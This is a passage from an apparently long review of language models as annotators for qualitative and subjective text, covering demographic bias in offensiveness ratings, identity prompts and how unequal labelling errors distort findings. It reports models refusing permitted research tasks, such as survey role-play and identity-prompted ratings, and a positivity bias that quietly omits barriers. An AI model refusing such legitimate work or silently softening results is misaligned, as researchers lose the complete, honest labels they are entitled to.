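The choice of model matters. Nguyen and Ahmad found that the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, would not answer survey questions about abortion or homosexuality. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had several models answer a survey about abortion in the role of women with different backgrounds. Llama 3.1 8B refused for 8% to 10% of the 627 women in each run, and no other model refused. Its refusal rate also varied with the women's demographics and was 75% for those whose race was given as "Other", compared with 8% for white women. Although that task was role-play rather than coding, the result suggests that a different model could have read many more of the survivors' accounts.

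Other failures came from how the researchers set up the task. When they asked for "codes", the models often discussed slang, as if the men had been speaking in code, so the researchers mostly asked for "themes" instead. The 1B model produced far fewer codes when it was given a whole interview at once than when it was given the interview in pieces, and those codes matched a much smaller share of the human codes.

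The best run of the 8B model matched all 11 human codes, but it generated 6,968 codes, only 14% of which matched a human code. With that many attempts, matching all 11 isn't very impressive. Grouping reduced the list to 45 codes, which matched only 4 of the 11. The model's run with the worst initial results matched 7 before grouping and 5 after, so it ended up ahead of the best one. Many of the missing codes must have been in the output at first and then disappeared when the program grouped and renamed them.

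A program also decided which codes matched, treating two as the same if their similarity score was above 0.6, a threshold the researchers chose after reading a sample of matches. Codes that score above this threshold can still differ in important ways, as an example from *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study of human-robot interaction, shows. A participant complained of "sexism, racism, and ableism". The human code was "Concern over ableism and other biases" and the model's was "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". The pair scored 0.639, above the threshold, even though the model's code left out the bias against disabled people that the human coder had put first.

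### Omissions without refusals

As the ableism example shows, a model can leave something out without refusing the task, and this is harder to notice than a refusal because the output looks complete. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026) reports a "positivity bias" in models' analysis of interviews about health centres. The models emphasised what the centres did well and underreported the barriers they faced. If a model did the same with refugees' accounts of an aid programme, the programme would look better than it was.

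More recent models still have trouble with short answers and local terms. In *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), GPT-5.4's ratings of the quality of interview answers agreed strongly with people's overall. Of the 40 excerpts where the two differed most, 10 involved short replies such as "mm-hmm", which the model usually rated lower than people did. In another 19, speakers used terms specific to their culture or setting without explaining them, as when Marines mentioned "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war).

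These 40 excerpts were the worst cases, and it is hard to say how much such language raised the risk of error without knowing how common it was in the other excerpts. Still, both features would be common in the Cox's Bazar interviews. One father there said his son was "still in Noorani" and would go on to "Hafezi", two stages of religious schooling. ChatGPT and both Llama models coded that answer correctly, probably because he also mentioned teaching in a madrasa.

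Themes that depend on a culture can be much harder for language models to code than descriptive ones. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, a review of published studies, found that reported agreement between models and human coders ranged from 36% to 99%. In one of those studies, by Sakaguchi and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 agreed with the human coders more than 80% of the time on "personal experience" but only about 30% on "fate".

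### Where newer models did well

The most encouraging results come from a test that imitated interviews in a refugee camp. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) gave 46 model configurations 150 accounts of what people in the camp still needed. Each configuration chose the main need in each account from nine codes, such as food, education, physical safety and "inclusivity", which covers discrimination. Two experienced coders had done the same task and disagreed on only 5.3% of the accounts, and a lead researcher settled those cases.

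Of the 46 configurations, 32 agreed with the final human codes at a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80, a common standard for reliable coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.92, close to the 0.94 between the two human coders. When it differed from them, it usually chose a real but less important need, and it picked something absent from the account in only 0.9% of cases.

The stronger models rarely refused. Among the 14 that the researchers examined closely, unusable answers of any kind, including refusals, never exceeded 2.1%, and six models had a rate of 0.0%.

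Letting the models reason before answering raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.61 to 0.82 and that of Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, from 0.66 to 0.90. Mistral Large 3, another open model, scored only 0.17. A team that must keep its interviews on its own computers can therefore do well or very badly, depending on which open model it picks and how it runs that model. Zhu and colleagues' results with two small Llama models may be a poor guide to how Gemma would perform.

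Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 150 refugee accounts in English, guided by seven real quotations from refugees and by outlines that specified the main need, the competing needs and the style of speech. The researchers had good ethical reasons for this, since people who describe their needs to an aid agency have not agreed to help test AI. They also checked the accounts against real interviews, and the human coders found them realistic and difficult. Even so, accounts written by one language model are probably easier for another to interpret than the words of real refugees after two translations.

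The coding was also easier because each account had one main need, which the outline had specified in advance, whereas an answer in the Rohingya study could have several codes or none. Because the speakers were invented, there were no real differences in schooling or background to include in a regression of coding errors. KoboToolbox, which ran the test, also offers AI coding in its software. It reduced this conflict of interest by keeping the human coders away from the prompts and publishing the results for all 46 configurations.

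Results on real data from the aid sector are more modest. *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis* (Wen, Clough and Paton, 2025) used three datasets from Tearfund, a British Christian charity. GPT-4o agreed with human coders at a kappa of 0.61 to 0.65 when it could assign several themes to each text. That is respectable for an older model on a harder task, but an overall kappa can't show whether errors were more common for some respondents than for others.

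## Deciding whose judgement the labels should match

The tests so far counted a model as right when it matched the human label, which is reasonable when the question is whether a refugee mentioned food. This standard works less well for offensiveness, because offence is partly the reader's reaction, and readers differ. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, give an example from a set of Reddit comments that people rated from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Two raters aged 18 to 24 gave "Still not as scary as autism" a 5, while most raters aged 45 and over gave it a 1, although they probably all understood the comment.

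Politeness has the same problem, since whether a colleague's email sounds rude depends on how the reader expects colleagues to write. Other constructs have a correct answer because a researcher has defined them, as the clinical psychologists did for "exploration".

This section is about the readers who label the texts, who may be very different from the people who wrote them. Even a model that understood every dialect perfectly could match some readers' judgements better than others'.

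### What a majority label hides

Suppose ten people label each of 100 comments as offensive or not. Eight belong to group A and two to group B, and to keep things simple, members of the same group always agree. The two groups agree on 70 comments and disagree on 30. Group A wins every vote, so the majority label is always group A's label. A model then labels the same comments, with these invented results:

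| | Comments | Model matches group A | Model matches group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups agree | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| Groups disagree | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 60 |

The model scores 80% on the majority label, which many reviewers would accept, but it matches group A's label on 25 of the 30 disputed comments. Scoring it against each person's label separately lowers the score only slightly, because eight of the ten people are in group A. The model agrees with group A on 80% of comments and with the other two people on 60%, so its average score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76%.

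A second model might do equally well on the undisputed comments but match each group on 15 of the disputed ones. It would match each group on 70 comments in total and score 70% on the majority label, so a researcher who chose by that score would pick the first model. Even a model with a perfect score would match group B on only 70 comments.

Averages can hide disagreement too. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, show a comment about abortion laws that four men rated 2, 2, 3 and 3 and four women rated 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the men thought the comment mildly offensive and the women were split. To capture this, the researchers compare whole distributions. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of each group's ratings that are $k$ or lower, the similarity is

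$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|P_k - Q_k\right|.$$

A score of 1 means the groups have identical distributions, and 0 means they are at opposite ends of the scale. The four shares are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women. The absolute differences add up to 1, so the similarity is 0.75.

### The same comments in five studies

Researchers disagree about whether models favour some groups' judgements. Sen and colleagues reviewed 211 papers on models and demographic groups, of which 29% concluded that models represent people well and 31% that they do not. Findings on offensiveness are easier to compare because five teams used the same 1,500 Reddit comments. These come from the POPQUORN collection, which also includes 3,718 emails rated for politeness. The raters were a broadly representative sample of Americans who reported their gender, race, age and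 education.

Four papers compared models' ratings with people's in tests that gave the model no particular identity. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) had nine models rate each text and measured how far each rating was from each group's average. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) also used group averages, but correlated the models' ratings with them. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) measured the distance from each person's own rating, and *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) counted exact matches with individual raters.

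| Study | Models | Size of the groups | Result for offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-4 | White raters covered 1,500 comments, Black raters 1,003, Asian raters 708 | GPT-4 was 0.22 points further from Black and Asian averages than from White ones |
| Schäfer and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude | 3,396 ratings by White people, 559 by Black people, 336 by Asian people | 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black raters than from White ones; no significant gap for Asian raters |
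| Brown and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 197 white raters, 65 others | More matches with white raters, by about 5 percentage points at most |
| Alipour and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79% White, 13% Black, 8% Asian | GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.67 for White, 0.48 for Asian and 0.42 for Black raters |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | 12 open chat models | 251 raters in all | Closer to White than to Black raters in 9 of 12 models, by 0.023 on average on the 0-to-1 scale |

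The results of all five studies lean the same way on these comments, even those of Brown and colleagues, who conclude from four datasets that under-representing particular groups "is not a substantial concern". But the lean was not universal among the nine models that Sun and colleagues tested. The gap for Black raters ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 points and was not significant for Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B.

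A gap of 0.2 points on a five-point scale is about as large as the difference between Black and White raters, who gave these comments average scores of 2.10 and 1.87.

The studies found little or no difference between men's and women's ratings, but this result also depends on the sample. In the full data, men and women rated the comments almost identically (1.88 and 1.89). In the 1,000 ratings that Mehrotra and colleagues sampled from that data, men rated the comments significantly more offensive than women did (1.77 against 1.58).

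### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the gap in group averages is an artifact of having few raters in some groups. Suppose half of every group would rate a comment 1 and half would rate it 3, and the model rates it 2. If a group has one rater, the model is always 1 point away from that group's average. If a group has four raters, their average is usually closer to 2, and the model is 0.375 points away on average. The model appears to match the larger group much better, even though opinion is split the same way in both groups.

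This affects the results from Sun and colleagues, because many comments had just one Black or Asian rater. Occhipinti and colleagues checked for the problem by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. Most of the gaps then disappeared for base models, which have had only pretraining, while the racial gaps shrank but remained in every chat model. Schäfer and colleagues also avoided the problem by using individual ratings in their comparison, and they still found a gap for Black raters. The evidence for a gap with Asian raters is weaker, though their 336 offensiveness ratings were too few to rule out a small one.

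The conflict is sharper outside POPQUORN. Brown and colleagues and Alipour and colleagues both ran GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on NLPositionality, a set of labels from volunteers on an opt-in website. Brown's team found that the models matched non-white annotators more often than white ones. Alipour's team found the lowest correlation for Black annotators, as in most of their five datasets:

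| Dataset (GPT-4o mini) | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | – | – | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.48 | – | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Three choices could explain the opposite results on NLPositionality. Brown's team put everyone who wasn't white into one group, so a close match with Asian annotators could hide a poor match with Black annotators. The teams also seem to have sorted or selected people differently, since the annotators were 28% white in one study and 62% in the other. Finally, the human annotators had judged whether posts were hate speech, while Brown's team asked the models to judge toxicity, which is a broader category.

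Alipour and colleagues found a consistent gap across all five datasets only between Black and White annotators. Having few annotators in a group also lowers correlations, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In NLPositionality, 9% of annotators were Hispanic and 7% were Black, yet the model's correlation with Hispanic annotators was much higher.

Differences between groups look smaller when researchers count how often a model's labels match those of individual annotators. Brown and colleagues report probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, apparently on a scale where 0.5 means no difference between groups. If a model matched one group's labels half the time, it would match the other's at most about 55% of the time. In a regression on 219,359 annotations, Alipour and colleagues found that the odds of a match were about 11% lower for Black annotators than for White ones after adjusting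 for other factors. That would lower a 60% match rate to about 57%.

These small numbers are compatible with the larger gaps in correlations. One person's labels contain a lot of quirks that no model could predict, and averaging over a group removes many of them. A model's lean towards one group is therefore easier to see in averages, as long as each group has enough raters.

Both teams also found that disagreement among annotators predicted matches far better than demographics did. In Alipour's regression, adding measures of difficulty, annotator sensitivity and agreement within groups raised the explained variation (pseudo-$R^2$) from 0.015 to 0.213. A difference between groups may therefore reflect which texts they received or how readily particular annotators took offence. But the result is partly arithmetic, because if five of ten people call a post toxic and five don't, a model will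 match exactly half of them whatever it answers. The measure of difficulty comes from the same labels the model is scored against, and some of the disagreement may be between the groups, so the measure's strong effect doesn't make a gap between groups unimportant.

### Telling the model to answer as someone else

One possible remedy is to give the model an identity, for example by adding "you are a Black woman aged 35 to 39" to the prompt. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this on 23 open models, using POPQUORN and a set of tweets that people had rated for intimacy. It helped most of the base models, which researchers rarely use for annotation. It made almost no difference to the chat models on average, but their results improved slightly for White people and men and got worse for Black people, Asian people and women.

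Similarity fell most for offensiveness. Asking a chat model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale, and asking it to answer as a Black woman lowered its similarity to Black women by 0.087. The table compares how far each group's ratings were from the overall average with how far the prompt moved the chat models' ratings, in points on the five-point scale.

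| Group and task | Real difference from the average | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White, offensiveness | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black, offensiveness | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Black, politeness | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Asian, politeness | −0.11 | +0.12 |

The models' ratings exaggerated how much more offensive Black raters found the comments, and showed a difference for women that was absent from the human ratings. For Asian raters' views of politeness, the models' ratings shifted in the wrong direction. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that identity prompts activate stereotypes.

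An identity prompt can still raise accuracy by accident. Without one, the models rated the emails about 2.5 for politeness, while people rated them 3.3. Most identity prompts raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to people's ratings in general. Only 5 of the 11 identities moved the ratings in the direction that the named group actually differed from others. A general instruction to rate emails more generously might have worked just as well.

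The prompt can also make the model understate disagreement within a group. When prompted to rate the abortion comment as a woman, Llama 3.1 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Only two of the four women had chosen that answer, and one had chosen the highest rating, but the model gave the top two ratings almost no probability.

Refusals make some gains look better than they are. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5's error in predicting Black raters' offensiveness ratings fell by 0.18 points when the prompt mentioned a Black person. But it gave no valid answer in 71% of cases, compared with 1% when the prompt mentioned no identity, so the improvement applies only to the comments it rated. GPT-4 always answered, and the effect of mentioning an identity varied by group and task. For politeness, its error rose by 0.13 points for Black raters and fell by 0.11 for Asian raters.

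### Placebo identities and longer profiles

Schäfer and colleagues added a placebo control, which the other studies lack. Some of their prompts gave the model a rater's real gender, race, age, occupation and education. The placebo prompts instead described a person by height, star sign, house number, favourite colour and something they enjoyed, none of which should affect whether a comment is offensive.

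The placebos changed the ratings substantially, in some cases more than the real identities did, especially for offensiveness. So a researcher who adds an identity and sees the labels change has little reason to think the new labels reflect that group's view, because much of the change could come from adding personal details of any kind.

Schäfer and colleagues still conclude that real identities have a more systematic effect, because the placebo changes did not depend on which star sign or house number the model received. By contrast, Claude's politeness ratings changed by 0.16 points when it answered as someone aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 when it answered as someone over 65. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings changed by 0.29 points for non-binary people, compared with 0.18 for men and 0.20 for women. However, each pattern appeared in only one of the two models, and the figure for non-binary people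 comes from 124 ratings. This analysis measured only how much the ratings changed, not whether they moved closer to the group's own ratings.

Adding more detail about the rater doesn't reliably help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five tasks with five open models. The right combination improved four of the models on toxicity, the most promising task. When the prompt included annotators' political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ, Mistral 7B's agreement with them rose from 0.276 to 0.323 on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no identity in the prompt, and adding race lowered Llama's score from 0.349 to 0.252. Adding age raised Mistral's accuracy on emotion by 12.9 percentage points, but every identity prompt made Gemma and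 DeepSeek worse at that task.

The full profile never gave the best result on toxicity. This is partly luck, because the researchers report the best score for each number of attributes, and eight attributes make 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full profile. Luck can't explain all of it, because there are 70 combinations of four attributes, yet the models that improved did best with one, two or three. Anyone using such a prompt should choose the combination on one set of labelled texts and test it on another.

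The problem seems to persist in newer models. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive different age groups found the comments. For people aged 50 and over, its average error was 27.9 percentage points when the prompt included no identity and 28.4 when it included one. Across the eight models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, identity prompts gave the most variable results and were often the worst option.

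One reason may be that demographic categories are a poor guide to an individual's judgements. Two women of the same age, race and education can easily disagree about a joke. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that further training on annotators' demographics barely improved models' predictions of their ratings, while training on the annotators' own ratings helped much more.

### Asking about the group directly

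A researcher can ask a model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, instead of asking it to play a woman. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 120 comments, using at least 50 members of the relevant group who had each given their own opinion of the comment. One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. It was also more accurate than one person's guess about the group, even when that person belonged to it.

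This is a lower bar than it sounds. If a share $p$ of women find a comment toxic, the typical error from asking $n$ of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $n = 4$, the error is about 0.24, so a model could be off by 24 percentage points and still do as well as four women. Such a model is useful to a researcher who can afford only three or four raters, but it doesn't replace a proper sample.

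The method was also least reliable for the groups where researchers would need it most. In a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, the model's error grew as the group became more specific and was generally larger for less common racial groups. On the toxicity comments, people were better than most models at predicting where men and non-binary people would differ.

Letting a model reason first often made its estimates worse, although reasoning had helped some models code the refugee accounts. Amin and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models tended to drift from estimating people's reactions to applying a definition of toxicity. Applying a definition helps when labels should follow a codebook, but these labels should match people's reactions.

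### Choosing a standard

The right standard depends on what the study claims. For example, a study might count how many messages from residents to city council members broke the council's written rules on abuse. Trained coders who know those rules should then supply the gold labels. An expert standard is also the easiest for other researchers to apply again, and it suits theoretical concepts that ordinary readers don't share. But it can't support a claim that residents or councillors found the messages abusive.

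A majority label makes sense if the question is what most residents would consider abusive, or if someone has to make one decision per message, such as whether to remove it. The raters then need to resemble the city's residents, because a majority of whoever signed up on a crowd-work site doesn't represent any particular population.

If the researcher wants to know whether Black councillors receive more messages that they experience as abusive, the labels should come from Black councillors, or at least from Black raters. Mehrotra and colleagues argue for estimating each group's judgement separately whenever groups disagree meaningfully, and statistical methods can combine a limited number of these human labels with a model's labels for the remaining messages. However, each group needs enough raters, and small groups are the hardest to recruit. The group categories are also crude, since whether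 a person has received threats before may matter more than their race.

Keeping the full distribution of answers preserves the most information. It is the natural choice for studying which messages divide people, and it lets later researchers apply a different standard to the same data. But estimating the share of people who find a single message abusive to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 raters, and the texts that Occhipinti and colleagues used had about six each. A chat model can't easily replace the missing raters, because it tends to put nearly all its probability on one or two answers. Pooling ratings across many messages makes this easier if the researcher needs only the average level of disagreement.

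Researchers should choose the standard before they compare models. In the invented example, the first model scores higher against the majority label and the second scores higher against group B's label, so someone who has already seen the scores could make a case for either model.

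## How unequal errors change a study's findings

Once a researcher has decided whose judgement counts as correct, sensitivity and specificity measure how far a model departs from it. These two rates are enough to calculate the percentage the model's labels will give for each group, and therefore whether a comparison between groups will be correct.

### From error rates to reported percentages

Suppose that a share $p$ of a group's texts are truly angry. The model labels two kinds of text "angry": the angry ones it detects and the calm ones it gets wrong. With sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, the share it reports is

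$$q = Se \times p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p).$$

Rearranging gives

$$q = (1 - Sp) + (Se + Sp - 1)\,p.$$

The term $1 - Sp$ is the reported share of anger when nobody is angry. The factor $Se + Sp - 1$ is the number of points the reported share rises for each one-point rise in the true share. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, the reported share is 5% in a group with no anger and rises 8 points for every 10-point rise in the true share.

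If both rates are the same in groups A and B, the false alarms cancel out of the comparison:

$$q_A - q_B = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_A - p_B).$$

A true gap of 10 points is then measured as 8. The measured gap is too small but in the right direction, and two groups that don't differ will look alike except by chance. The main drawback is that the researcher needs about 56% more texts ($1/0.8^2 = 1.56$) to detect the gap as reliably.

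### Creating, hiding and reversing a difference

Now let the specificity differ. Suppose that 30% of the texts are angry in both groups and the model finds 85% of them in both. Its specificity is 95% for group A but only 85% for group B, perhaps because it mistakes B's dialect for anger, as GPT-4o-mini did with the Los Angeles tweets that Dorn and colleagues studied. With 1,000 texts per group, the results are:

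| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly angry texts | 300 | 300 |
| Angry texts the model finds | 255 | 255 |
| Calm texts the model labels angry | 35 | 105 |
| Total the model labels angry | 290 | 360 |

The researcher reports anger in 29% of group A's texts and 36% of group B's, although the true rates are equal. The 7-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 11 points and a p-value below 0.001. The model labels 92% of A's texts and 85% of B's correctly, and many reviewers would accept its pooled accuracy of 88.5%.

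Collecting more texts makes the false gap more likely to reach statistical significance. It would usually fail to do so with 200 texts per group, but would almost always do so with 10,000. Replication doesn't help if the second team uses the same model. With 1,000 new texts per group, that team would have about a 92% chance of finding the false gap again.

The same error rates have different effects when the groups truly differ:

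| True share, A | True share, B | Reported, A | Reported, B | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 29% | 36% | Creates a gap |
| 30% | 20% | 29% | 29% | Hides a 10-point gap |
| 30% | 25% | 29% | 32.5% | Reverses a 5-point gap |
| 30% | 40% | 29% | 43% | Exaggerates a 10-point gap to 14 |

ChatGPT's labels for the Rohingya interviews hid a difference in ambition between refugees and their hosts, an effect similar to the one in the second row.

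How common the label is determines which kind of error matters most. When the true share $p$ is the same in both groups, the false gap is

$$q_B - q_A = (Se_B - Se_A)\,p + (Sp_A - Sp_B)(1 - p).$$

If only 2% of the texts were angry in both groups, the model would report 6.6% for A and 16.4% for B. A 10-point difference in sensitivity would instead create a gap of only 0.2 points. Someone studying a rare label such as hate speech should therefore worry first about false alarms that are more common for one group.

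### When even random errors exaggerate

The shrinking rule applies to a comparison of two percentages, but not to every analysis. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) describes a widespread misconception that labelling errors can only shrink estimates. In a regression with several predictors, or in a logistic regression, even random errors can push an estimate away from zero. Errors related to the study's variables can push it in any direction, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives business researchers the same warning.

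TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a real case of unequal errors in 448,000 news-site comments that human annotators had labelled for toxicity and for whether the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Perspective, the toxicity detector, matched the human toxicity labels 92% of the time, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer had disclosed an identity. The correlation between disclosure and these mistakes was only 0.12.

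The researchers then asked whether comments with more likes were less toxic. A regression found a small negative effect of likes when it used Perspective's labels, but no detectable relationship when it used the human labels. In a collection this large, even a very small effect can be statistically significant, but a researcher with only Perspective's labels would have had no reason to doubt the false effect.

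TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that had used trained classifiers to label text. Of these, 85% reported figures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for its classifier's errors.

### The same message in two dialects

In most real collections, a researcher can't tell how much of a reported gap between groups comes from the model, because the groups also write different things. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) avoided this problem by using 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Nineteen models labelled both versions.

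On average, the models labelled the dialect version angry 15 percentage points more often and toxic 9 points more often. All 19 models labelled the dialect version angry more often, but the gap was statistically significant for only nine, partly because there were just 20 pairs of messages. A false gap of 15 points is about twice the one in the invented example.

The largest gap was in "professional tone", which the models assigned to the dialect versions 77 points less often. How much of that is error depends on whose judgement the label should match. Many readers treat standard English as part of sounding professional, and the study had no human labels for comparison. The anger result is easier to interpret because the two versions have the same content. However, Törnberg made the dialect versions by systematically applying a list of grammatical features, and ordinary messages may contain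 fewer of them.

Names had much smaller effects. Törnberg put names associated with different ethnic groups into 211 otherwise identical short biographies. The models called people with Black names aggressive 1.2 points more often than people with White names, and self-disciplined 6 points less often. Some gaps favoured minorities. For example, every model rated people with Arab names more hireable, by 7.6 points on average. Only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons were significant after a correction for the number of tests.

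If about a tenth of the texts received the label, even a gap of 1.2 points would become statistically significant at roughly 5,000 texts per group. Researchers often use language models because they have that many texts to label.

### How often the conclusion is wrong

Baumann and colleagues measured how often labelling errors change the answer to a research question. They took 37 labelling tasks from their 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one set of texts than in another. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For about half the hypotheses, they split the texts by existing information, such as party or the author's gender, and for the rest, by keyword,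 such as whether a tweet mentioned "Trump".

The researchers tested every hypothesis once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest overall risk, along with labels assigned at random.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
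|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: a significant difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses: no significant difference where the human labels show one | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Wrong signs: a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of the false-positive rate and the combined rate of misses and wrong signs. For GPT-4o, it is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31%. This is the share of wrong conclusions a researcher should expect if half of the hypotheses were true, rather than a simple share of the 2,361 hypotheses.

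The size of an effect was often wrong even when the conclusion was right. GPT-4o's estimates of real differences were off by an average of 41%, and fewer than 3% were within 10% of the correct size.

The false positives are the best evidence here of unequal errors. If a model made mistakes equally often in both sets of texts, its labels would seldom show a difference where there was none. Random labels showed a false difference 8% of the time and GPT-4o's labels 26% of the time, so GPT-4o's errors must often have been more common in one set than in the other. This is to be expected when the sets differ by a word like "Trump", which can itself influence a model's labels.

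### What predicted the wrong conclusions

The risk ranged from as low as 5% for humour to above 65% for some models on political ideology, factuality and the framing of issues. The risk can be low even when the labels aren't very accurate. Humour, for example, was far from the easiest task in the tests by Ziems and colleagues, which used jokes from the same collection.

Baumann and colleagues used a regression to see what else predicted a wrong conclusion. The most important predictor was whether the test had found a significant difference, followed by the task and by how close the result was to the significance threshold. The labels' F1 score accounted for 8% of what the regression explained, and prompt style for about 0.1%. The regression explained 15% of the variation, so a researcher who knew all of these facts still could not have identified the wrong conclusions with much confidence.

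High F1 scores also gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, labeling whether an essay mentioned being a housewife, some labels had an F1 of 93, but half of the conclusions drawn from them were wrong. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where human annotators agreed more.

Conclusions were least reliable near the significance threshold. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive almost 70% of the time. Some of these errors would occur with any labels, because a second team of human coders could easily get a p-value of 0.04 from texts that gave the first team 0.06. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their human-labelled results are estimates, but report that allowing for this changed the overall risk little.

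By picking the right model and prompt, a dishonest researcher could have found a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and reversed 68% of the real differences. Even with only the seven best models, false positives were possible for 70% of the hypotheses.

The study does not show whether conclusions about underrepresented populations are wrong more often than other conclusions. Nearly all of the texts are in English, and the researchers did not test whether the risk was higher for hypotheses about minority groups.

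The 18 models are also from 2025 or earlier. Stronger ones would probably do better, but the gains were already slowing. Increasing Llama's size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowered the risk by 14 points, while increasing it from 8 billion to 70 billion lowered it by only 5. Baumann and colleagues also tried to correct the results with human labels, which reduced false positives but led to more misses.

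### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, followed up on this work with a simulation that helps explain why accuracy predicts so little. They invented 10,000 patient records, some of which mention a bad reaction to a drug. The true effect of a new drug on reactions, as a logistic regression coefficient, was 1.0. Three simulated annotators then labelled the records:

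| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a random 15% of records wrong | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two annotators with nearly identical accuracy gave opposite impressions of the drug's safety, and the least accurate annotator came closest to the truth. It was only slightly closer than the last one, with an error of 0.38 against 0.43, so random errors are far from harmless, but their direction is easier to guess in a simple comparison like this one.

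Yang and Wang also reran two published studies with eight open models. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American pupils. Trained people had scored the pupils' essays, and the original effect was 0.44. The effect was also positive with all eight models, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35.

Random errors could explain much of that shrinkage. If the effect is measured in standard deviations and a model's differences from the human scores are unrelated to the programme, the effect should shrink in proportion to the correlation between the two sets of scores. Gemma 3 27B's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, so its estimate should have been about 0.29, but it was 0.35, the highest of the eight models. gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation, 0.73, but produced a smaller effect than Gemma, so a researcher who chose the model that agreed most with people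 would not have got the most accurate estimate.

The other study had found that Russian state television mentioned the country's officials more often with good economic news than with bad. Some models reproduced this result, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B produced the opposite. The models disagreed with the original crowd workers, and with each other, on 29% to 66% of the news items. This much disagreement suggests they interpreted the task differently. It would be worth checking how clearly the instructions defined "attributing" news to an official before concluding that either group of models was wrong.

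Unequal errors change a comparison between two groups in the same way whether the groups are pupils in and out of a programme or speakers of two dialects, although neither study compares underrepresented people with anyone else.

### When errors cancel

A model can also make many errors and still get the total right. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 tweets, 43.0% of which human annotators had labelled hateful. One of the models, Zephyr, labelled the same share hateful. But it missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets (31.6%) and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285 (23.9%), so the errors cancelled out in the total.

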